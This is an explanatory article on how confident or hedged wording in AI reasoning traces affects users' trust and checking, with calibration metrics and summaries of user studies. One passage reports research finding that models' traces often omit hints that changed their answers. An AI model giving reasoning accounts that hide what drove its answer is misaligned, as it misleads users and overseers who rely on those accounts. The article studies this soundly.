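# Expressed certainty in AI reasoning traces and its effect on user trust

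## What does it mean for displayed reasoning to sound certain?

A reasoning trace is the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A model that writes out intermediate steps therefore has more text to draw on when it reaches the answer, and it tends to do better on mathematics, coding and other problems with many steps. Researchers first prompted models to write these steps to make their answers more accurate, but Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) point out in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that people now also read them as explanations and use them to judge whether to believe the answer.

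A reasoning trace can sound certain or doubtful, and readers may take that tone as a clue to whether the answer is right. How reliable that clue is depends largely on the model and on how the product changes the trace before displaying it.

### What users of current products see

The reasoning text beside an answer may be the raw trace, a summary of the trace, or an explanation written after the answer. The term *displayed rationale* covers all three, which can look alike on a screen. In the trust experiment reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), DeepSeek R1 produced the raw traces, GPT-4o-mini summarised them, and DeepSeek V3 wrote arguments for the answers R1 had already given.

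Most users of the large commercial systems see only a summary of the model's reasoning, if they see any of it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the thinking text is always a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. On newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the developer sees the summary only by requesting it. In Anthropic's own chat app, users can open the summary by clicking an expandable section marked "Thinking" above the response, according to *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*.

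OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens of the models it hosts and offers developers a summary on request. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT's reasoning as usually placed in a drop-down that the user can open or ignore. Similarly, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models return only the final output by default. Developers can switch on "thought summaries", which Google describes as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts, but a simple request may not produce one.

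Raw traces come mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek also returns them through its hosted service. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, thinking is on by default and the chain of thought arrives in a separate field from the answer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also produce a readable raw trace, but the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to show end users a summary instead, as ChatGPT does.

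When a second model summarises a reasoning trace, the wording that users see is partly the summariser's. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summariser could drop every "maybe" and still keep all the ideas. Findings about the tone of raw traces may therefore not apply to their summaries.

Even a raw trace need not record the computation behind the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. In the rest, the trace omitted something that had evidently changed the answer. Both models date from early 2025 and planted hints are an artificial test, so the percentages are weak evidence about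 current systems, but they establish the general possibility that a trace omits what influenced an answer. That possibility is a reason for caution about Anthropic's advice to app users that reviewing the summary can help them verify how Claude reached its conclusion. If a trace can omit what produced an answer, its tone may also be a poor guide to how firmly the model's computation favoured that answer.

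### One trace in three wordings

Suppose someone asks a model which day of the week falls 100 days after a Tuesday. Here are three versions of an invented trace, with the same steps and answer.

| Wording | Trace |
|---|---|
| Hedged | I think fourteen weeks make 98 days. That would probably leave two days. So it might be Thursday, but I am not sure. |
| Neutral | Fourteen weeks make 98 days. That leaves two days. So it is Thursday. |
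| Confident | Fourteen weeks clearly make 98 days. That obviously leaves two days. So it is Thursday, without doubt. |

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers expressed certainty, such as "I think", "probably", "might" or "I am not sure". A *booster*, such as "clearly", "obviously" or "without doubt", raises it. The arithmetic and the answer, Thursday, are correct in all three versions. If 97 replaced 98, three days would remain and the answer would wrongly become Friday, but each version would read just as smoothly. Hedges and boosters are grammatical whether the sentence they appear in is true or false.

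Real displays vary in the same way. In OpenAI's documentation, a sample summary for a question about the capital of France includes the booster "It's a well-known fact". The sample in Anthropic's guide, on the greatest common divisor of two numbers, shows the divisions and the result without any comment on their certainty.

*Verbalised confidence* is confidence that the model states explicitly, as a number ("70% sure"), a level ("confidence: high") or a sentence. It overlaps with hedging, since "I am not sure" is both. Researchers can compare a stated 70% directly with how often such answers are right, but they must first convert "probably" into a number, and two readers may choose different numbers.

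*Decisiveness* is how certain a passage sounds to a reader, scored from 0 to 1 on its wording alone. As an invented example, a reader might give the hedged version 0.3, the neutral one 0.85 and the confident one 0.95. The last two scores are close because a flat assertion already sounds fairly sure, so a trace with no boosters can still score high. The score also depends on what a hedge applies to. "There may be a quicker method, but the answer is Thursday" contains a hedge but expresses no doubt about the answer.

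### Four quantities that "confidence" can mean

People who call a model "confident" may be describing the text, the system that produced it, that system's track record, or their own impression. The table gives an invented value for each of these, for a trace that uses boosters throughout on a harder question.

| Quantity | How a researcher obtains it | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| How certain the text sounds | Score the wording for decisiveness | 0.95 |
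| How certain the model is internally | Estimate it from token probabilities, hidden states or repeated samples | 0.60 |
| How likely the answer is to be right | Count the right answers among comparable ones | 0.50 |
| How likely the reader thinks it is to be right | Ask the reader | 0.85 |

A model's internal certainty is called *intrinsic confidence*, and it is always an estimate. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers can check the probability it gave the answer. They can also train a small classifier to predict whether the answer is right, using the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. The simplest method is to ask the model the same question ten times. If six attempts agree on the answer, intrinsic confidence is 0.60. These methods can give different figures for the same answer.

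Intrinsic confidence can also differ from the chance of being right. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer on all ten attempts, which makes its intrinsic confidence 1 by the sampling method. Any single answer is either right or wrong, so a 50% chance of being right means that half the answers in a group of similar ones are right. The figure therefore depends on which answers the researcher counts as similar.

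*Faithful calibration* is the match between how certain a model sounds and its intrinsic confidence, whether or not it is right. It is poor in the table, where the model sounds 0.95 certain but its intrinsic confidence is 0.60. *Reader calibration* is the match between a reader's belief that an answer is right and how often such answers are right. It is also poor, because the reader's belief is 0.85 and the model's accuracy is 0.50. Fixing faithful calibration would not necessarily fix reader calibration. A trace that sounded 0.60 certain would still overstate the model's accuracy, and a reader might ignore its hedges and judge the answer by the trace's length or by how much they like the product.

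### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

*Trust* is a reader's reported attitude towards an answer or a system, which researchers usually measure by asking. *Reliance* is acting on the answer or accepting it. The two don't always match. An accountant in a hurry may report little trust in a tool but still copy its figure into the accounts, and a scientist may think highly of a model but still redo its calculations. Reliance is appropriate when the answer is right. The problem is accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones.

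*Scrutiny* is checking the reasoning. Studies usually measure it by whether a reader flags an error, so researchers need traces whose errors they already know. Lim and colleagues planted exactly one mistake in each trace and measured trust and willingness to verify separately; the two did not always change together. A high number of flags is poor evidence of good checking unless the study also includes correct traces, because a reader who marks every trace as faulty will catch all the errors but also wrongly flag every correct trace.

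These distinctions affect which conclusions a result can support. If people rate a confident trace as more trustworthy on a questionnaire, that doesn't show whether they would have accepted a wrong answer from it.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When confidence is well calibrated, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster could announce a 50% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated over the year, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell which days to take an umbrella.

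Psychologists make nearly the same distinction for people's judgements of themselves. Fernandes and colleagues use *metacognitive accuracy* for how closely people's self-evaluations match their actual performance, and *metacognitive sensitivity* for how well people's confidence distinguishes their correct judgements from their incorrect ones. Both concern a person's own answers, whereas reader calibration concerns a person's belief about the model's answer. In practice, the two can be hard to separate when someone has just adopted the model's answer.

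Researchers put numbers on these ideas with three standard measures. Take ten answers, five right and five wrong, to which a model attached these confidences:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The researcher sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of all answers:

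ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − mean confidence in bin|

In this example, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25, where zero is perfect. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, an ECE of 0.25 could also come from an underconfident model. This model is overconfident, since its average confidence is 75% and only 50% of its answers are right.

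The *Brier score* works answer by answer, without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong answer adds 0.36. The total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 3.05. Dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.305, where lower is better. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so the two wrong answers at 90% account for more than half of the total.

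*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 of them, and 12 are ties, so AUROC is (9 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.60. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

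The three measures can disagree sharply. The next table keeps the same ten answers and changes only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% in place of 90%, and 40% in place of 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 90% for each right answer, 80% for each wrong one | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1.00 |

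Assigning 50% to every answer gives perfect calibration but doesn't help a reader choose between them. Lowering the original figures to 60% and 40% removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the last row, the ranking is perfect but the calibration is the worst of the four. A reader who knew that 80% from this model means "wrong" could sort the answers without a mistake, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would accept all ten. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, so it is useful as a single summary figure but a poor guide to which of the two is at fault.

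Ten answers can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to judge a model. Even if a model were right nine times in ten when it stated 90% confidence, a batch of five such answers would contain three or fewer right answers about 8% of the time. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so two studies that bin the same data differently may report different errors.

Researchers can compute AUROC for displayed reasoning from decisiveness scores or a simple count of hedges, because it needs only an ordering. ECE and the Brier score need probabilities, and a decisiveness score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a passage has an 80% chance of being right.

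Readers often give no probability either, only a verdict on whether the answer is right. For such verdicts, Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of wrong answers among those a reader judged correct. In the first example above, a reader who accepted only the five answers at 90% would have a false trust of 40%, against 50% for a reader who accepted everything. But the first reader would also have rejected two of the five right answers, so false trust should be reported alongside the share of right answers the reader accepted, here 60%.

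## Why do people treat confident wording as a sign of being right?

Someone who asks a question usually can't tell how often the source is right about such things, but they can tell how sure it sounds, so they judge it by that. People judge each other the same way, and psychologists had studied how they do this with advisers and witnesses well before anyone tested it with language models.

### Human advisers and witnesses

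The *confidence heuristic* is the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested for it by asking college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser's judgements were moderate and reasonably well calibrated, while the other's were more extreme and overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. The advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought they were and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls the students believed they had made.

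In the third experiment, students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard, seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly. This gives little support to the idea that people trust confident wording out of mental laziness.

Trusting confident speakers makes sense if they sound sure mainly when they are right. Suppose three advisers each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. A client gains a point for accepting a right answer, loses a point for accepting a wrong one, and scores zero for looking the answer up instead.

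| Adviser's tone | Right when sure | Right when unsure | Score from accepting only sure answers | Score from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks accuracy | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 48 | 40 |
| Unrelated to accuracy | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Always sure | 70 of 100 | none | 40 | 40 |

If an adviser's tone tracks accuracy, a client who accepts only confident-sounding answers accepts just six of the 30 wrong ones and does better than a client who accepts everything. If tone is unrelated to accuracy, the same client rejects 28 right answers, accepts 18 wrong ones, and does worse than a client who ignores tone. If the adviser always sounds sure, tone can't help the client tell right answers from wrong ones, and the client accepts all 30 wrong answers. A client can rarely tell from one answer which kind of adviser is speaking.

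Listeners revise their view of a confident speaker when they learn that the speaker made an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. According to *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript, in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain and either did or did not make a mistake about when a thief left a room. The sure witness was more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was.

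In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. They then favoured the unconfident one. The samples are small, with about a dozen students per transcript in the first experiment, but the reversal appeared in both experiments.

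In a 2008 paper with two more car-accident experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a valid clue only when they have no other information. Once people have evidence of how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy, they rely on that instead. On this account, the confidence heuristic is a starting assumption, and a fairly good one among people who face consequences for being confidently wrong.

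The correction depends on someone exposing the error. In court, the other side's lawyer has a strong reason to do so. A person who asks a language model something they don't know may act on a wrong answer without ever finding out, and so continue to assume that confident wording is a sign of being right.

### Text that is easy to read

Confident passages may be persuasive partly because they are easy to read. People tend to judge easily read text as truer, which psychologists explain by *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in information. A reader who gets through a paragraph without effort may take that ease as a sign that nothing is wrong. But a wrong answer can read just as smoothly as a right one, as in the day-of-the-week example.

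Fluency and expressed certainty are hard to separate. "It is Thursday" is both more certain and easier to read than "So it might be Thursday, but I am not sure", so an experiment that adds hedges changes both.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), a small study, gives some indirect evidence that clarity affects trust in AI answers. Crowd workers saw pairs of answers to the same question, one built on relevant passages that covered the topic well and one built on thin sources or none, and said which they trusted more. They chose the better answer in only 84 of 300 comparisons. When the researchers added truthful notes about each answer's sources or gaps, that number rose to 165. Participants who preferred the weaker answer often wrote that it was clearer or more practical.

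The study did not vary clarity on its own, so the answers people called clearer may also have contained more useful information. Only 21 workers took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The study gives a reason to take fluency seriously as a rival explanation, but it doesn't measure how much fluency matters.

### How readers respond to hedges in a model's answer

When no reasoning trace is shown, a reader has little besides the wording of an answer to judge it by. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) isolated the wording almost completely. They showed 25 people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". Without seeing Marvin's answer, participants chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later.

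People relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening contained a booster or was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. *Rel-A.I* (2024), which uses a similar task, treats plain statements as less informative to study because people rarely override them.

The result for plain statements matters more in practice than the one for boosters. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions without prompting them to express certainty, only about 5% of the replies contained a hedge or a booster. Readers would probably have taken most of the other 95% as confident. This may be simply because people who state something flatly in conversation are normally vouching for it. Removing every "clearly" and "without doubt" from a model's answers would therefore do little to make them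 sound less sure.

Participants in that experiment had only the phrasing to go on, which probably exaggerates its effect. In a preregistered experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, 404 US crowd workers could use any source, including their own internet searches, to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups also saw answers with linked sources, presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose questions on which it was right exactly half the time.

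One group saw AI answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the AI answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the group that saw no hedges.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
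|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | not asked |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | not asked |

First-person hedges lowered agreement and confidence and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges were also followed by lower agreement and confidence and higher accuracy, but these changes were smaller and could be due to chance. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference in the table was in people's wish to use the system, so the results don't establish that first-person hedges work and impersonal ones don't. Beliefs about the system's competence and honesty did not differ significantly between the three groups that saw it.

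An exploratory analysis suggests that impersonal hedges may have made people warier of the particular answer, while first-person hedges may have made them warier of the whole system. On questions the AI got wrong, people who never saw a hedge answered correctly 33.0% of the time. People in the impersonal group did about the same when the answer was unhedged (32.8%) but better when it was hedged (48.0%). People in the first-person group did better even when the answer was unhedged (43.6%), and better still when it was hedged (52.0%).

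The participants' comments fit this interpretation. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed the question or conflicting information.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so readers couldn't use them to tell whether an answer was right. Readers became more accurate because the hedges made them more cautious towards a system that was wrong half the time. Within the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy by about 15 points on wrong answers and lowered it by about 12 points on right ones. At those rates, random hedging would lower accuracy overall once the system was right on more than about 57% of questions. For first-person hedges, the gain was about 8 points and the loss 3, which puts the break-even point near 74%.

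These are rough calculations from exploratory figures, and people might react differently to a system they knew was good. But a system that is right nine times in ten would need to hedge mainly on its wrong answers. Even in the experiment, the people without AI were the most accurate.

### The gap between what a model "knows" and what readers infer

A model's intrinsic confidence could in principle be used to decide where its text should hedge. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that confidence readers pick up from the text. They used token probabilities to estimate each model's confidence in its answers to questions from two standard test sets, then had the model explain the answers it had chosen. Across the main experiments, 301 US participants each read explanations for 40 questions and estimated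 the probability that each answer was right.

In the first experiment, 122 of these people saw the models' ordinary explanations. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated how often the models were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the AUROC figures show (0.5 is no better than chance).

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's own confidence | AUROC of readers' judgements |
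|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' token probabilities held a fair amount of information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached readers. Believing they knew the topic well didn't help readers either. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% had a calibration error of 0.289, compared with 0.292 for everyone else.

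A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the wording and length of the models' explanations. The explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with each level. Readers were also more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident when they saw only the answer and the statement of certainty. But the long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the statement alone, and the statistical test favoured no difference between them.

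Fluency doesn't easily explain the effect of length, because reading 115 words takes more effort than reading nine. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people were reading shallowly and treating length as a clue to accuracy. Reasoning traces can be many times longer than these explanations, so experiments that vary the certainty expressed in them have to keep length constant or risk confusing the effect of certainty with the effect of length.

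The researchers then reanalyzed their second experiment to see what happened when the wording matched the model's confidence. The model had written all three wordings for every question, so they kept only the responses where the participant happened to see wording that suited the model's confidence on that question, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. In this subset, readers' calibration error was well below its level with ordinary explanations, and their discrimination improved for all three models.

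Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A reader who rightly doubts an answer still needs a way to find a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, which may be why hedges raised their accuracy but not the accuracy of participants in this study.

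Filtering old responses provides weaker evidence than showing matched wording to new people. Participants in the second experiment never saw a consistent series of well-placed hedges, so they could not learn that the hedges were worth heeding. For this reason, the benefit in real use could be larger than the estimate. It could also be smaller if a model's confidence is less informative on the questions people ask in practice.

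### What a confident error does to later trust

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people can learn how much to rely on a system's wording. Three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with Marvin, with feedback after each round and the same scoring as in the adviser example. When boosters appeared only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, people made the correct choice in 97% of rounds.

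Another group saw five confidently wrong answers among the first 20 questions and relied on them 73% of the time. After that, confident answers were always right and hedged answers were always wrong, but people made the correct choice in only 86% of rounds. They relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, against 3% in the control setting. The confident errors seem to have made people less sure what either kind of wording meant.

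Hedging on five right answers, the opposite mistake, did no lasting damage. Those participants scored 66% in the early rounds and 98% in the later ones. The groups were small. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out people who were not trying, so ordinary users would probably score lower.

The same asymmetry appears in an earlier betting game. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 invented questions, each with an answer and a percentage confidence from a simulated AI. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome. For most of the game, right answers came with higher confidence than wrong ones. In one condition, the AI's answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong, each with a confidence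 of at least 70%.

People who saw those five errors bet about 5 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the group that never saw them. After the errors, their earnings grew by 4.0 cents a question, compared with 5.2 cents in the unaffected group. Five correct answers given with low confidence did slightly less harm, with earnings growing by 4.2 cents a question afterward. The harm from underconfidence lasted, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

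The damage to trust grew with the number of confident errors. A single error had no clear effect on later bets. After nine, people at first judged only 72% of answers correctly. They partly relearned how to read the confidence figures, judging 84% correctly from question 41 onwards, but their average bet hardly moved, from 5.6 to 5.8 cents.

The game expressed confidence in percentages, so it is better evidence about stated confidence in general than about phrases such as "without doubt". Together with the witness studies, it is strong evidence that people trust a source less after they discover it was confidently wrong. This also makes correct answers less useful, because someone who no longer believes a system's confidence won't benefit from it when the system is right. In both AI experiments, participants learned the correct answer after every question, which chatbot users rarely do.

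### What users do outside the laboratory

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's reply in real conversations. The pairs came from two public collections, mostly of conversations with ChatGPT, covering 2023 to 2025. A language model sorted the replies, 368,644 of which responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 71.3% of these, the user carried on without questioning the answer. In the other 28.7%, the user either checked the answer, by asking for a source or whether the assistant was sure, or challenged it by disputing or correcting it.

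Users checked and challenged answers slightly more often, relative to accepting them, when the answers contained a hedge. After adjusting for topic, answer length, model and stage of the conversation, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher for hedged answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations that began as requests for technical help, users checked hedged answers more but challenged them less.

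The association between boosters and checking was close to zero, with a wide margin of error, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 8% higher when boosters were present. Someone who had read only the laboratory studies would probably have expected less scrutiny when boosters were present.

Several explanations could reconcile the two. Models may use emphatic wording more on subjects where people already have opinions, or when a user has just pushed back. Some users may simply find emphatic wording irritating. Biswas and Lin had no record of which answers were right, so they couldn't tell whether a challenge was a well-founded correction or the user's mistake. The study also can't show that wording caused any of the replies.

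These associations are all small. An answer's features, including its hedges, boosters and links, predicted the user's next reply only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.551. The opening topic, type of request and stage of the conversation did somewhat better, at 0.592. Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged answers more than 70% of the time.

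Users challenged answers with a visible reasoning trace more often than answers without one, by a ratio of 1.28. However, people may turn on reasoning for harder or more disputed questions, and the balance between checking and challenging went in opposite directions in the two collections.

Transcripts also miss any checking that users do outside the conversation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of unhedged ones. A user who searched, was satisfied and moved on to the next question would look in Biswas and Lin's data like someone who accepted the answer without questioning it.

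## Does confident wording in the reasoning raise trust or lower scrutiny?

Two experiments varied how certain a displayed rationale sounded without changing its reasoning. On factual questions, confident wording raised people's trust and made them more likely to accept the answer. On moral questions, it barely affected trust or agreement, but people reported fewer errors in the reasoning. Both results need caution because the answers in the factual experiment were apparently all correct, and the main figures in the moral one combine flawed and sound reasoning.

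### One sentence of certainty or doubt

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, recruited 68 English-speaking adults through Prolific, a paid research platform. Each participant saw six short yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. For each one, they read a model's answer and step-by-step rationale, then said whether they accepted the answer, how confident they were in that decision, and how much they trusted the information and the system.

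Three of the six rationales were sound and three contained a planted factual or logical flaw. In each set of three, one ended with a sentence expressing certainty, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", one with a sentence expressing doubt, such as "I'm somewhat hesitant about how I think about this question", and one with neither. Every participant saw each combination of soundness and wording once.

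| Measure | Certain sentence | No sentence | Doubtful sentence | Sound rationale | Flawed rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.87 | 3.64 |
| Answer accepted | 96% | 91% | 84% | 94% | 86% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 | 5.77 | 5.47 |

The wording and the soundness of the rationale both had statistically significant effects on all four measures. Much of the wording effect came from the doubtful sentence, which significantly lowered trust in the information compared with no sentence. The rise in that trust from 3.97 with no sentence to 4.14 with the certain sentence could be due to chance, but the certain sentence did significantly raise trust in the system and people's confidence in their decisions.

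Sun and colleagues also varied when the rationale appeared, showing it with the answer, after a short delay, or only if participants clicked a button. The timing made no significant difference to any measure, but with about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed anything short of a fairly large effect.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The flawed rationale for the Miami question starts with the claim that the city is in California, followed by a statement that it is on the Atlantic and the correct conclusion that it is not on the West Coast. The model's answer seems to be correct throughout the experiment, even when the rationale is flawed. The questions came from a public dataset with known answers, and for each one the researchers prepared a sound rationale that supported the dataset's answer and a flawed one of similar length and structure. They describe no condition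 in which the model's answer was wrong.

If every answer was right, accepting it was always the best decision. People rejected 16% of right answers after a doubtful sentence and only 4% after a certain one, so the confident wording helped them on this measure. It could hardly have hurt them, because there were no wrong answers to accept. Sun and colleagues warn that certainty cues can miscalibrate trust when they don't match the quality of the reasoning. That is plausible, and the experiment supports part of the argument by showing that a single sentence can shift trust, but it provides no evidence on whether people accept more wrong answers as a result.

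The experiment also doesn't show whether a confident ending makes up for bad reasoning. The published averages for the certain sentence combine sound and flawed rationales, and the researchers don't report the six combinations separately. The sentence may have raised trust in the Miami-in-California rationale as much as in the sound one. It may instead have reduced trust there, as confidence did for the courtroom witnesses who turned out to be mistaken, and a larger gain on sound rationales could have hidden the drop. The researchers came closest to measuring scrutiny when they asked participants whether each rationale seemed correct and consistent with the answer. But they used the question to check that the planted flaws had worked, and they don't report how the replies varied with the wording.

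Some participants noticed the flaws. One became warier because "the final answer seemed more right, while reasoning said something else". Others said they liked explicit statements of uncertainty because these helped them decide how much to trust the AI, or that they liked seeing it correct itself. So people may welcome expressions of doubt and still trust a particular answer less because of them, as they should if the doubt is justified.

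In *ReTrace* (2025), a small test of a tool that turns reasoning traces into diagrams, some participants felt more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations, while most of the others tied their trust to how well they had understood the reasoning. The questions were too easy to show which reaction was wiser, since participants judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly with every type of display.

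### Rewording the whole chain of reasoning

The moral-judgement experiment, first posted in 2025 and since revised, changed the wording throughout the rationale. The participants were 800 US workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one scenario, with an image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the conduct was morally wrong. They then said whether they had found an error in the reasoning and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the response.

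The researchers started with error-free chains written by GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, and checked each one by hand. To create a flawed chain, they picked a sentence that the verdict depended on and altered the chain in one of three ways.

| Chain | What the researchers changed | Error reported | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | Nothing | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
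| Omission | Removed the sentence and smoothed over the gap | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | Reversed the sentence's main claim, so that it clashed with other steps | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | Added a plausible detail found in neither the image nor the description | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were by far the hardest to notice. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but they can see that a step is missing only if they work out what the argument needs. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have seen the gap and thought the step too obvious to mention, so an unreported omission is not always a failure of checking.

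Participants missed the error and also gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust in 27.5% of trials with an omission, 14.5% of those with a contradiction and 13.0% of those with a hallucination. An appendix gives higher figures for omissions, 42% when the verdict was right and 35% when it was wrong, which are hard to reconcile with 27.5%. The exact rate for omissions is therefore uncertain, but it was the highest of the three error types in both sets of figures.

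The researchers also prepared three versions of each chain, one with hedges added, one with boosters added and one unchanged. Steyvers and colleagues found that greater length raised readers' confidence, but length can't explain the results here because the versions differed by only 1.5 tokens on average.

| Wording | Error reported | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
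| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

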